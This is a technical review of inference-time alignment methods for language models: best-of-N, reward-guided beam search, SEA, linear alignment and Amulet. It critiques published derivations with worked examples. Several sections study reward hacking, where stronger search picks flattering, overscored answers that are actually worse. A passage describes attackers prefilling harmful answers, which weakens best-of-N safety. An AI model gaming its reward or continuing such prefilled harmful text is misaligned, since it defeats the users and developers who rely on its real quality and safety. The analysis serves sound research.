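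The paper proposes a fix, VGB, which lets the program delete recent text as well as add to it, so it can undo an earlier choice after a low score. The probabilities of adding and deleting depend on the scores and the language model. For a broad class of scoring errors, the paper proves that the result does not get worse as answers get longer. It also shows that ordinary beam search can fall short even when every partial score is exact. TPO uses the same kind of reward model as these searches but scores only complete answers, so it avoids the problem of scoring unfinished text.

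### Accurate rankings and poor guidance

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accuracy predicts how well a reward model guides generation. The study combined personalised reward models, which adapt to each user from a few of that user's choices, with language models of up to 7 billion parameters, using the ARGS rule.

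They also calculated each method's policy accuracy, which is how often the full ARGS score is higher for the preferred answer in a pair of existing answers. The two kinds of accuracy ranked the methods quite differently. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.08 and 0.31 on a set of summaries and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM, a dataset with more varied preferences.

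On the summaries, MPU had a reward-model accuracy of 76.8% but a policy accuracy of 55.1% with the largest language model. That language model reached 64.6% without guidance, so MPU made its rankings worse. Another method, LoRE, scored 82.6% and 81.0% on the same two measures. A personalised reward model can work well inside ARGS, but we can't tell whether it will from its accuracy on finished answers.

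Ranking existing answers is easier than writing new ones, so Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a test in which a model reads the abstract of a research paper and writes a title in the style of its author. ROUGE-1 measures the word overlap between the model's title and the real one, from 0 to 100. One alternative to reward guidance was to put eight examples of the author's preferences in the prompt, chosen either at random or for relevance to the new abstract.

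| Size of Qwen2.5 model | No guidance | Best reward-guided method | Random examples | Relevant examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

Reward guidance scores higher than examples in the prompt for the two smaller models, but lower for the two larger ones. At 7 billion parameters, relevant examples add 3.4 points to the unguided result, while the best reward model adds 0.5.

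Reward-model accuracy was only weakly related to these results. At 7 billion parameters, a general reward model with 85.0% accuracy and the LoRE model with 65.6% both led to a ROUGE-1 score of 46.0. The equal scores suggest that the user-specific part of the reward hardly affected which tokens the program chose. A variant of LoRE with 85.0% accuracy lowered the score to 41.1, well below the result without guidance.

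Rezk and colleagues then scored each method's outputs with the same reward model that had guided the search. GenARM, a method that trains its reward model to score single tokens, had its guided titles scored above the unguided ones 99.8% of the time at 7 billion parameters. But the guided titles overlapped slightly less with the real titles, at 45.2 against 45.5. A high score from the reward model that guided the search is therefore very weak evidence of better answers.

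The study has limits. The rejected title in each pair belonged to a different paper on a similar subject, so a reward model could reach high accuracy by matching topics without learning anything about style. A good title may also share few words with the real one. The reward models had at most 0.5 billion parameters, and the study did not test beam search or best-of-N. Even so, putting examples in the prompt is probably the best first step for personalising a model of 3 billion parameters or more.

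### More search finds more errors

Even if a reward model is right about most answers, a stronger search makes its rare errors matter more. Take the student's email again. Suppose that 60% of the model's replies are curt, with a real quality of 1, and 39% are polite, with a real quality of 2. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. The other 1% are long, flattering letters that never mention the late assignment. Their real quality is 0, but the reward model gives them a 3. Best-of-N then produces these averages:

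| N | Average reward score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 1.91 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| 16 | 2.15 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 2.47 | 1.05 |
| 256 | 2.92 | 0.15 |

The reward score keeps rising as the number of samples, N, grows, but real quality peaks at N = 6. Six samples have about a 95% chance of including at least one polite reply and only a 6% chance of including a flattering letter. With 64 samples, the chance of at least one flattering letter rises to 47%, and average quality is lower than with no search.

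Reward-guided search can choose worse answers because of over-optimisation, which many researchers call reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

One study tested this effect with 800 prompts and 12,600 answers to each from a small language model. It used an established reward model to measure real quality, and trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, on that model's preferences. Sometimes a quarter of the training labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters. In some runs, real quality rose with N, the number of answers compared, and then fell while the small reward model's score kept rising. When the small reward model's scores conflicted with real quality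 throughout, the best choice was not to search.

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that, as best-of-N uses more samples, average real quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Over-optimisation is therefore not inevitable, since quality may improve steadily. They state the result for any bounded measure of quality, but it seems to need a further condition. If quality falls, rises and falls again as answers' scores increase, the average can change direction more than once. When the average has a single peak, a developer can raise N until real quality starts to drop.

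*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the results of reward-guided search depend on the task. It used one reward model with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 200 school mathematics problems and 200 harder competition problems.

| Method | School problems: reward | School problems: accuracy | Competition problems: reward | Competition problems: accuracy |
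|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | −1.44 | 32.0% | 6.19 | 27.5% |
| Best-of-8 | −1.22 | 42.5% | 4.84 | 19.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 0.47 | 46.0% | 6.49 | 15.5% |
| Best-of-64 | 1.78 | 57.0% | 7.41 | 16.0% |
| Chunk-level beam search | −0.53 | 37.0% | −2.02 | 0.5% |

On the school problems, reward and accuracy rose together. On the competition problems, increasing the number of samples from 8 to 64 raised the reward by more than half but lowered accuracy from 19.5% to 16.0%, far below the accuracy of an ordinary answer. Chunk-level beam search solved only one competition problem in 200. Its final reward was also very low, so over-optimisation is an unlikely cause. The search scored the text after every eight tokens, and eight more tokens of a calculation probably give a reward model little useful information.

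Best-of-N can also level off without getting worse. In another test by Yuan and colleagues, its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 70.7% with 8 samples to 73.0% with 64 and 74.8% with 256.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested beam search with widths from 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. Each continuation was a full reasoning step, and a search of width W chose among W² candidates at a time. One set of runs ranked the candidates by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it, and favored lower values. The other set ranked them with a process reward model for mathematics.

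| Model | Ranking by | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process reward | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Process reward | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
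| Mistral-7B | Process reward | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

With the process reward model, all three language models did best at width 4. With perplexity, a wider beam never helped noticeably and may have hurt two of them. The drop for Llama is uncertain because the standard error at width 4 was 3.4 points. Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 biology questions that Mistral answered correctly at width 1 and wrongly at width 4, and found that the wrong solution consistently had the better perplexity score.

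### How far to search

Dalal and colleagues derive a limit on the number of candidates from two quantities. The gap, Δ, is how much better the one right candidate is than the wrong ones, and σ is the typical size of the random error in a score. The highest of m random errors averages roughly σ√(2 log m), so it grows slowly as the program compares more candidates. Once it exceeds Δ, the best-looking wrong candidate will on average score higher than the right one. This happens when the number of candidates passes

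1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is 2.6 candidates if the gap equals the typical error, 8.4 if it is twice the error, and 91 if it is three times the error. With W² candidates per step, these limits allow widths of 1, 2 and 9, so a somewhat better reward model can support a much wider search.

The formula is a guide to when scores become unreliable, but it doesn't prove that search does harm beyond that point. If errors are purely random, the right candidate is still more likely to be selected than any single wrong one, so choosing by score is better than choosing at random. Search does worse than random choice only if high scores go with low quality, as they do for the flattering letters.

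Developers can't observe Δ and σ directly, so Dalal and colleagues suggest testing a few questions to see whether width 2 beats width 1, and checking the difference between the two best scores at each step. In their biology runs with perplexity, this difference was below 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections. In one of these selections, the program dropped a correct solution that trailed a wrong one by 0.009.

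The HedgeTune method of Khalaf and colleagues calculates the best setting. It needs a sample of answers that have both ordinary reward scores and trustworthy ratings, for example from a much larger reward model. It uses these to estimate how real quality changes with N and find the N at which quality peaks, which would be 6 in the email example. The developer has to do this only once, but the result is only as reliable as the ratings.

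Khalaf and colleagues also recommend soft best-of-N, an existing method that picks among the N answers at random, with probabilities given by a softmax of λ × reward, so it does not always pick the highest-scoring answer. At λ = 0, the scores have no effect, and at very high λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. In one test, they made the reward misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With the best λ, soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more real quality than best-of-N with about 50 or more samples.

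The sampling method best-of-Poisson draws a new random number of samples for each question. When scores are evenly distributed, it comes very close to the optimal policy for the usual objective, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 higher for the same average reward. Developers choose the average number of samples instead of setting both N and λ, but a flawed reward can still lead the method to choose worse answers, as it can with best-of-N.

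### Near-copies in the beam

If one opening has a high score, its extensions usually have high scores too. After a few steps of beam search, all the kept answers may share that opening and differ only in their last words. A wide beam then offers little more choice than a narrow one.

*Massive-scale Decoding for Text Generation using Lattices* (2021) measured this for likelihood beam search by counting new pairs of neighbouring words. Raising the beam width from 16 to 128 added few. Diverse beam search, a variant that penalises similarity between groups of beams, produced more variety but substantially worse text.

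Evidence on reward-guided search is more mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. Quamar and colleagues counted distinct word pairs across all of a model's answers. For DeepSeek-7B, their blockwise search of width 1 reduced the share of distinct pairs from 0.74 to 0.70 on harmful questions and from 0.73 to 0.69 on film reviews. Yuan and colleagues measured repetition within each answer, on a scale where 1 means no repetition. On questions about common misconceptions, ordinary answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and those from chunk-level beam search both scored 0.85, but ARGS, which guides the model at every token, scored only 0.53. Guidance at every token can therefore make a text very repetitive. Neither study compared the answers within one beam, so it is still largely unknown whether reward guidance produces near-copies there.

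Indirect evidence comes from *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which compared guided beam search with drawing the same number of complete solutions independently. It measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. Beam search had higher coverage when the number of solutions was small, but fell behind as the number grew. Its disadvantage was larger on harder problems and on problems unlike those in the training data. Coverage doesn't depend on picking the right solution at the end, so beam search must have lost correct solutions during the search, either by discarding them or by exploring too many similar ones.

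### Answers the model never proposes

A search can only return text that the language model has proposed. Yuan and colleagues put this in a formula: if each sample has a probability p of being a good answer, the chance of at least one good answer among N samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

At p = 1%, the chance that 64 samples include a good answer is 47%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 samples. At p = 0.1%, the chance with 64 samples is 6%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. Drawing more samples also makes the reward model's errors more likely to matter. In the email example, if the model writes a good reply 1% of the time, a search with enough samples to find one would be just as likely to find a flattering letter.

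Step-by-step search relaxes this limit when every step of a good answer is fairly probable, but it doesn't help when the model hardly ever proposes one of the steps. This can happen when an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Yuan and colleagues found that best-of-N became less safe as the attacker supplied more words, because nearly all the samples continued the harmful answer.

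An alternative, simple energy adaptation (SEA), gradually changes one answer instead of choosing among many. It starts with the logits for every position in an ordinary answer. In each round, it calculates how a small change in each logit would affect a combination of the reward and the answer's log-probability under the original model. It then moves all the logits in the direction that improves this combination and adds a little random noise. After typically up to 50 rounds, it turns the logits into words and has the model fix repetitions and unfinished sentences. With enough rounds, SEA should in theory sample from the optimal policy. Because every position changes at once, the end of an answer can influence its beginning.

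Yuan and colleagues tested SEA on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 66.0% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| Best-of-64 | 43.9% | 28.3% | 8.9% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 24.8% | 23.7% | 6.4% |
| SEA | 5.6% | 6.9% | 3.9% |

SEA's advantage is largest for the smallest model, as one would expect if a shortage of good candidates limits the other methods. On the competition mathematics problems, SEA raised accuracy from 27.5% to 32.0%, while every search method lowered it.

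Only part of this success comes from the reward. When Yuan and colleagues removed it, SEA still reduced the smallest model's share of harmful answers from 66.0% to 19.6%. They attribute this to the random noise, which lets the method explore more answers, but the final rewriting step may also have removed harmful text. SEA also has to calculate gradients through both the language model and the reward model, so unlike chunk-level beam search, it can't steer a model behind a commercial interface.

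## Linear alignment: the formula and the algorithm

Linear alignment alters the logits before the program picks a token, so unlike a search, it changes the language model's token probabilities. Gao and colleagues released the method in January 2024 and presented it at ICML, a machine learning conference, later that year. At every position, a program runs the same model with and without a preference prompt, then moves the logits further in the direction the prompt shifts them. Their paper derives this rule as an approximation to preference training. The rule is sensible, but the derivation contains algebraic errors, and its key step is a definition rather than a proof.

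### Maximising value near the original logits

The derivation starts from a value function, Q. For a given preference, Q(z) is the reward a model can expect if it draws the next token using the logits z and then continues the answer. The best logits would be those with the highest value, but a large move away from the original ones could damage the model's other abilities. Gao and colleagues therefore limit the size of the move, as in trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015. With z₀ for the original logits, the aim is to maximise

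Q(z), subject to distance(z, z₀) ≤ δ

Unlike the usual objective, this one allows any move up to the limit δ at no cost and forbids longer ones.

Nobody knows the exact shape of Q, so Gao and colleagues replace it with its first-order Taylor expansion, a straight line that has the same slope as Q at the starting point:

Q(z) ≈ Q(z₀) + g · (z − z₀)

The gradient g has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, which is the rate at which the value rises with that token's logit. The dot product multiplies each entry by the change in the matching logit and adds the results. If g is 0.2 for "writing" and −0.1 for "sorry", then raising the logit of "writing" by 1 and lowering that of "sorry" by 1 adds about 0.3 to the value. The starting value Q(z₀) doesn't depend on the new logits, so the program only has to maximise g · (z − z₀). Gao and colleagues trace this use of a linear approximation to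 a 2019 paper on policies that follow a normal distribution.

### The best step within the limit

The next task is to define distance. Gao and colleagues use a p-norm, which raises the size of each logit's change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. They then assume that the new logits follow a probability distribution centred on the original ones:

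density(z) = exp(−φ × ‖z − z₀‖ₚᵖ) / Z

The double bars stand for the p-norm. The positive number φ sets how quickly the density falls with distance, and Z makes the total density equal to one. With p = 2, this is the bell-shaped normal distribution. The new logits must not be too improbable, so −log density(z) may be at most δ. Substituting the formula for the density and rearranging gives

‖z − z₀‖ₚᵖ ≤ (δ − log Z) / φ

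With p = 2, the permitted logits fill a ball around z₀ with radius R = √((δ − log Z) / φ). A linear function always reaches its maximum at the edge of such a ball, at the point that lies straight along the gradient from the centre. The solution is therefore

z* = z₀ + R × g / ‖g‖

Dividing the gradient by its own length gives a vector of length one, and multiplying by R makes the step as long as the limit allows. The size of the gradient therefore doesn't affect the result. For example, doubling every reward would double the gradient but leave the new logits unchanged.

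Gao and colleagues don't calculate R. They consider Z too complex to compute in practice, so they choose the step size by hand and judge its effect from the answers. For p = 2 and a constant φ, however, Z has a standard formula. The greater obstacle to calculating R is that the derivation gives no values for φ and δ.

### Self-contrastive decoding

The formula still needs the gradient of a value function, which would normally require a reward model and preference data. Self-contrastive decoding avoids both by running the same model twice and changing only the prompt. The name comes from contrastive decoding, a 2022 technique that compares the outputs of a strong model and a weak one.

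Gao and colleagues start with the difference between the model's output under the desired preference and its output under some other preference, averaged over all the other preferences a user might have. They treat the average output across preferences as the output without any preference prompt. The gradient then becomes

g = output with the preference prompt − output without it

The paper sets the difference equal to the gradient of human preference by definition. It justifies this by analogy with DPO, which uses a model's own probabilities as an implicit reward. Gao and colleagues do not prove the equality, and it doesn't hold in general.

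A simple case shows why. Suppose that each possible next token i leads to a known value vᵢ, so that Q is the average of these values weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Calculus then gives the exact gradient:

gᵢ = probability of token i × (vᵢ − average value)

A token with almost no probability has a gradient entry close to zero, however valuable it is. The difference between prompted and unprompted logits is not multiplied by the token's probability, so it can be large even for tokens the model would hardly ever choose.

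Averaging over preferences raises another problem. A token's overall probability is the average of its probabilities under the different preferences, but the same is not true of the logits that the algorithm subtracts. With two equally common preferences and only two possible tokens, if one preference gives a token a probability of 90% and the other gives it 50%, the average is 70%, but averaging the logits gives 75%. A real model without a preference prompt may also behave differently from the average of its prompted versions.

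The usual objective gives a better reason to expect the method to work. If the prompted model were the optimal policy for some reward, subtracting the unprompted log-probabilities from the prompted ones would recover reward/β, up to a constant, as comparing a tuned and an untuned model does in chunk-level beam search. Adding 4 times this difference to the original log-probabilities would give the optimum for a β one quarter as large, which gives the reward more weight. This is exact for a one-token answer but only approximate for longer ones, because the value of a token depends on how the model will continue. The reward here also depends on how the model interprets the prompt, which may differ from what the user meant.

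Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* that preference prompts for linear alignment must be "subtle", because large changes in the output make the gradient estimate poor. An instruction to write as a charismatic poet, for example, may change the probabilities so much that the difference is no longer a good estimate of the slope at the starting point. They suggest this may be one reason their own method did better than linear alignment on personal preferences.

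### The algorithm for one token

With z₁ for the logits the model computes when it also sees the preference prompt, the rule is

new logits = z₀ + step size × (z₁ − z₀) / ‖z₁ − z₀‖

The program applies it as follows:

1. Run the model on the question and the answer so far to get z₀.
2. Run the same model on the preference prompt, the question and the answer so far to get z₁.
3. Subtract z₀ from z₁ and divide the difference by its length.
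4. Multiply the result by the step size and add it to z₀.
5. Turn the new logits into probabilities and choose a token, by greedy choice or by sampling.
6. Add this token to the answer in both inputs, and repeat until the answer ends.

Both runs always continue the same answer, so the prompt is the only difference between them. The rule needs the logits, so it can't be used through a commercial interface that returns only text.

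For general preferences, Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 what style people usually like and condensed its replies into a list of principles. These include avoiding factual errors, refusing dangerous requests and explaining why, staying on the subject, and adding useful background. For personal preferences, the prompt contains a description of the user and an instruction to take that person's needs into account.

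In the earlier letter that begins "Dear Professor, I am", the logits without a preference prompt are 2.0 for "sorry", 1.0 for "writing" and 0.0 for "busy". If the prompt "be businesslike" changes them to 1.5, 1.6 and 0.0, the difference is (−0.5, 0.6, 0.0), which has length √(0.25 + 0.36) = 0.78. Dividing by this length gives (−0.64, 0.77, 0.00). With a step size of 3, the program adds (−1.92, 2.30, 0.00) to the original logits and gets (0.08, 3.30, 0.00).

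| Method | "sorry" | "writing" | "busy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference prompt | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Preference prompt alone | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Linear alignment, step size 1 | 36% | 54% | 9% |
| Linear alignment, step size 3 | 4% | 93% | 3% |
| Linear alignment, step size 8 | under 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With the prompt alone, about half of all letters would continue with "writing", compared with more than nine in ten under linear alignment at a step size of 3. A step size of 0.78 would reproduce the prompted model exactly, so a step size of 3 moves the logits 3.84 times as far as the prompt does. The KL divergence from the original probabilities is 0.13 with the prompt alone and 1.10 at a step size of 3.

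The same step has much less effect where the model is already confident. If the original logit of "sorry" were 10 and the prompt shifted the logits by the same amounts, linear alignment would lower the probability of "sorry" only from 99.98% to 99.1%. This helps keep the text coherent, because at many positions, such as the second half of a word, only one token makes sense.

The example can also test the linear approximation. Suppose "writing" has a value of 1 and the other two tokens have 0, so the expected value equals the probability of "writing". The exact gradient is (−0.16, 0.18, −0.02), which points in almost the same direction as the prompt's shift. A step of 3 along the exact gradient would give "writing" a probability of 93.5%, compared with 92.9% for linear alignment. The approximation predicts 0.98 at a step size of 3, where the true value is 0.93, and 2.21 at a step size of 8,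 which is impossible for a probability. A long step can still help, but the Taylor expansion no longer justifies it.

Amplifying a prompt can add to its effect in real models. Gao and colleagues tested seven models, using GPT-4 to compare each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under linear alignment or the preference prompt alone. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, linear alignment won 37% of comparisons and lost 18%, while the prompt alone won 28% and lost 17%. On Qwen-72B-Chat, the prompt alone made almost no net difference, with 16% wins and 15% losses, but linear alignment won 32% and lost 14%.

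### Errors in the published derivation

Both versions of the paper give the solution for a general p as

z* = z₀ + (φ / (δ − log Z))^(1/p) × (g / ‖g‖₂)^(1/(p−1))

The published formula inverts the factor that sets the step length. With p = 2, the factor equals 1/R, but the distance limit requires R. If φ is 1 and δ − log Z is 9, the step length should be 3, but the formula gives 1/3. Raising δ should allow a longer step, but in this formula it shortens the step.

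The mistake is in the last line of the derivation. Gao and colleagues first solve for a Lagrange multiplier, a number that balances the objective against the limit. For p = 2, their expression for the multiplier is correct, and substituting it into their previous equation gives R. An earlier line also has a sign error. It adds the term for the limit, but a maximisation problem requires subtracting it. This error would send the step away from the gradient, but the next line has the correct sign.

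Dividing by the 2-norm of the gradient is right only when p = 2. For other values above 1, the correct solution for each token i is

zᵢ* − z₀ᵢ = ((δ − log Z) / φ)^(1/p) × sign(gᵢ) × (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), with q = p / (p − 1)

The sign function is 1 for a positive entry and −1 for a negative one. If p = 4, then q = 4/3. Suppose the gradient's 128,000 entries differ only in sign. Even with the length factor corrected, using the 2-norm would make the step about 2.7 times as long as the limit allows. The paper also permits p = 1, where the exponent 1/(p − 1) is undefined. In that case, the best move changes only the logit with the steepest gradient.

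Zhu and colleagues later reprinted the formula with both errors, the inverted factor and the 2-norm. These errors matter little in practice to anyone who uses p = 2 and chooses the step size by hand, but because of them the published formula cannot be used to calculate a step size from a chosen limit.

### What dividing by the length does

Dividing by the length discards information about how strongly the prompt affects a token choice. If the prompt shifted the logits in the letter example by only a hundredth as much, to 1.995, 1.006 and 0.000, the difference would point in the same direction, so "Writing" would still have a probability of 93%, even though the prompt alone would hardly have changed it.

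Dividing the difference by its length can let noise determine the next word. Suppose the prompt has nothing to do with the next word but happens to raise the logit of "busy" by 0.01. The prompt alone would change the probability of "busy" from 9.0% to 9.1%, while linear alignment with a step size of 3 would raise it to 67%. If the prompt changed nothing, the program would divide by zero. Adding a small constant to the length before dividing, or skipping the update when the difference is very small, could avoid both problems.

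A large vocabulary has the opposite effect. Suppose the example had 10,000 more tokens, each with a negligible probability, and the prompt moved their logits up or down by 0.1. These tokens would almost never be chosen, but they would increase the length of the difference from 0.78 to about 10. A step size of 3 would then cover only 30% of the prompt's shift, and "writing" would get a probability of 31%, less than the 47% from the prompt alone. The exact gradient would not have this problem, because its entries for these tokens are almost zero.

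Adding a constant to all the prompted logits also changes the result, even though it leaves the prompted probabilities the same. Adding 5 gives 6.5, 6.6 and 5.0, and the difference becomes (4.5, 5.6, 5.0), with a length of 8.75. Most of the step now goes into raising all three logits together, which doesn't change the probabilities, and the probability of "writing" is only 32%. The constant would cancel in the subtraction if it were added to both sets of logits, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that the constants match, because its loss depends only on the probabilities.

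A program can remove the constant by subtracting each set's average logit from every logit in that set, which gives "writing" a probability of 93% whatever the constant is. Log-probabilities also work, because adding a constant to all of them would stop the probabilities from summing to one. The Amulet method of Zhang and colleagues compares log-probabilities and starts from the prompted model.

### The step-size test

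Gao and colleagues tested different step sizes on a multiple-choice task. They collected 60 real questions, used GPT-4 to expand them to 1,000, and removed near-duplicates, which left 536 questions about technology, daily life, careers, health and diet. Each question comes with descriptions of four users and an answer written for each user. For a question about exercises for a quick morning workout, the busy professional who wants interval training should get a circuit of burpees and squat jumps, and the yoga enthusiast should get sun salutations and stretches. For each question, the program picks one of the four users at random and prompts the model with that user's description to choose the best answer.

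On Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose fairly steadily from a step size of 0 to a peak near 3, then changed little up to 8, the highest value tested. In the paper's main results on these questions, Mistral-7B scored 66.1% by itself and 77.2% with linear alignment. An accuracy of 77% on 536 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. Because each answer is a single letter, the test also can't show whether a step size of 3 or 8 would cause repetition or other faults over hundreds of tokens.

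The result at a step size of 0 doesn't fit the published algorithm, which should return the unprompted model at that setting. That model hasn't seen the description of the user, and the program picks the user at random, so the model should be right about 25% of the time. But the chart starts at roughly two thirds, which Gao and colleagues describe as the result of normal inference. The model must have seen the description. Perhaps the program started from the prompted logits, or the point at 0 comes from a separate run with an ordinary prompt.

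The chart labels its horizontal axis "ratio", although the text calls the quantity a step size. A ratio would more naturally be a multiple of the prompt's shift, without any division by its length. The choice matters, as the letter example shows:

| Rule | Probability of "writing", three tokens | With 10,000 improbable tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| z₀ + 3 × (z₁ − z₀) / ‖z₁ − z₀‖ | 93% | 31% |
| z₀ + 3 × (z₁ − z₀) | 86% | 86% |
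| z₁ + 3 × (z₁ − z₀) | 94% | 94% |

Under the published rule, in the top row, a step size of 3 would probably be too small to amplify the prompt at all with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, unless the program calculated the length over only a few tokens. The reported gains are therefore easier to explain if the program multiplied the difference directly. The published algorithm doesn't specify which norm to use or which tokens to include. Anyone reproducing the method should check the starting point and the scaling in the released code before copying the value of 3.

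Zhu and colleagues use another variant as a separate baseline. It starts from the prompted model's probabilities and adds α times the difference between the prompted and unprompted probabilities. In the letter example, α = 1 gives "writing" a probability of 70%. Once α exceeds about 1.8, "sorry" gets a negative probability, so a program would have to replace negative values with zero. Working with logits avoids this, because the softmax always produces positive probabilities.

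### Effects on other abilities

An amplified prompt can also change answers that have nothing to do with the preference. Gao and colleagues ran two models on 11 standard tests with their general principles applied. The table shows five of these tests.

| Test | Vicuna-7B | With linear alignment | Mistral-7B | With linear alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.0 | 51.0 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
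| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 24.1 | 23.8 | 43.4 | 42.8 |
| Factual questions (NQ) | 14.6 | 18.8 | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 7.3 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 22.8 | 17.5 | 51.1 | 41.7 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that linear alignment largely preserves the models' abilities. In their six tests that compare the probabilities of fixed options, no score changed by more than 1.7 points. The larger changes all came from tests in which the model writes its own answer, including Mistral's loss of 9.4 points on SQuAD 2.0. These results contradict their claim that the main changes occur in the fixed-option tests. They attribute those changes to errors that shifting the logits can cause when every option is improbable, and say that tests with written answers avoid this problem.

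The principles may explain that loss. They are instructions to add background information, whereas SQuAD answers are short phrases from the passage. Linear alignment may therefore have strengthened an instruction that was wrong for the task. DPO training lowered the same score even more, to 36.8.

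## Stronger versions of the linear step, and the limits they share

Linear alignment takes one step per token, in the direction that a preference prompt shifts the logits. Zhang and colleagues considered this too basic to capture what a user wants, so their method, Amulet, runs dozens of rounds of optimisation before it picks each token. These rounds add up to a linear step from the prompted model with a fixed multiplier. Two methods from 2026 start from the same shift. REAR uses it to choose between whole answers, and MATO uses it to balance several preferences.

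### How Amulet optimises each token

Amulet, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, treats every token as a separate online learning problem, in which a program keeps improving its choices as information arrives. Let π₀ be the model's token probabilities without the preference prompt, and π₁ its token probabilities with the prompt. The program starts from π₁, calculates further policies π₂, π₃, ..., π_T, and draws the token from π_T.

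In round t, each candidate token a has the utility

uₜ(a) = α × (log πₜ(a) − log π₀(a))

A token's utility is positive if the current policy makes the token more probable than it was without the prompt. In the letter that begins "Dear Professor, I am", the prompt "be businesslike" raised "writing" from 24% to 47% and lowered "sorry" from 67% to 43%. With α = 2, the first-round utilities are 1.33 for "writing" and −0.87 for "sorry". Amulet uses no reward model and, like linear alignment, is based on the assumption that the user wants more of whatever the prompt changed.

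Maximising utility alone would put all the probability on one token. Each round therefore subtracts λ times the KL divergence from π₁, a penalty for drifting away from the prompted model. A second penalty, with a weight of 1/η, limits the jump from one round to the next. The new policy is the π that maximises

Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ [Σₐ π(a) × uᵢ(a) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₁)] − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ πₜ)

This is a form of follow-the-regularised-leader, a standard online learning algorithm that takes all earlier utilities into account in every round. Searching numerically for the maximum would be slow, but the problem has an exact solution:

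log πₜ₊₁ = [η × Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ uᵢ + tλη × log π₁ + log πₜ] / (tλη + 1) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Zhang and colleagues set α and λ to 2 and η to 10.

### Every round lies on one line

A short calculation, which is not in the Amulet paper, shows what the rounds add up to. Let d = log π₁ − log π₀ be the prompt's shift, and suppose that every policy so far has the form

log πᵢ = log π₁ + kᵢ × d + constant

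The starting policy has this form with k₁ = 0. The difference between log πᵢ and log π₀ is then (1 + kᵢ) × d, apart from a constant, so the utility is α × (1 + kᵢ) × d. When this goes into the exact solution, the coefficients of log π₁ add up to one and everything else is a multiple of d. The next policy therefore has the same form, with

kₜ₊₁ = [αη × Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ (1 + kᵢ) + kₜ] / (tλη + 1)

So all the policies lie on the line through log π₀ and log π₁, and the rounds only determine how far along it the program goes. With the published settings, k is 20/21, or about 0.95, after one update. The table shows k after further updates and the results for the letter.

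| T | k | Probability of "writing" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (preference prompt alone) | 0 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 70% |
| 3 | 1.46 | 79% |
| 20 | 3.52 | 96% |
| 60 | 4.63 | 98% |
| 100 | 5.15 | 99% |

Amulet treats each token as a separate optimisation problem, but the multiplier k is the same every time, because it depends on α, λ, η and T and not on the question, the prompt or the token. A program could calculate k once and replace all 60 rounds with a single addition, log π₁ + 4.63 × d.

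Amulet still avoids two weaknesses of the published rule for linear alignment. Arbitrary constants in the logits don't affect it. It also doesn't divide the shift by the shift's length, so a prompt that hardly matters at some position has little effect on the choice there. In the earlier example of an irrelevant prompt, Amulet with T = 60 would raise the probability of "busy" from 9% to only 9.5%, whereas linear alignment would raise it to 67%.

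### Convergence and the choice of settings

The Amulet paper proves that the policy converges to an optimal one, with the remaining KL divergence shrinking each round to at most 1 − η(λ + 1) times its previous value. The proof requires this factor to be between 0 and 1, so η(λ + 1) must be below 1. In the experiments, η(λ + 1) is 30, so the proof does not cover them.

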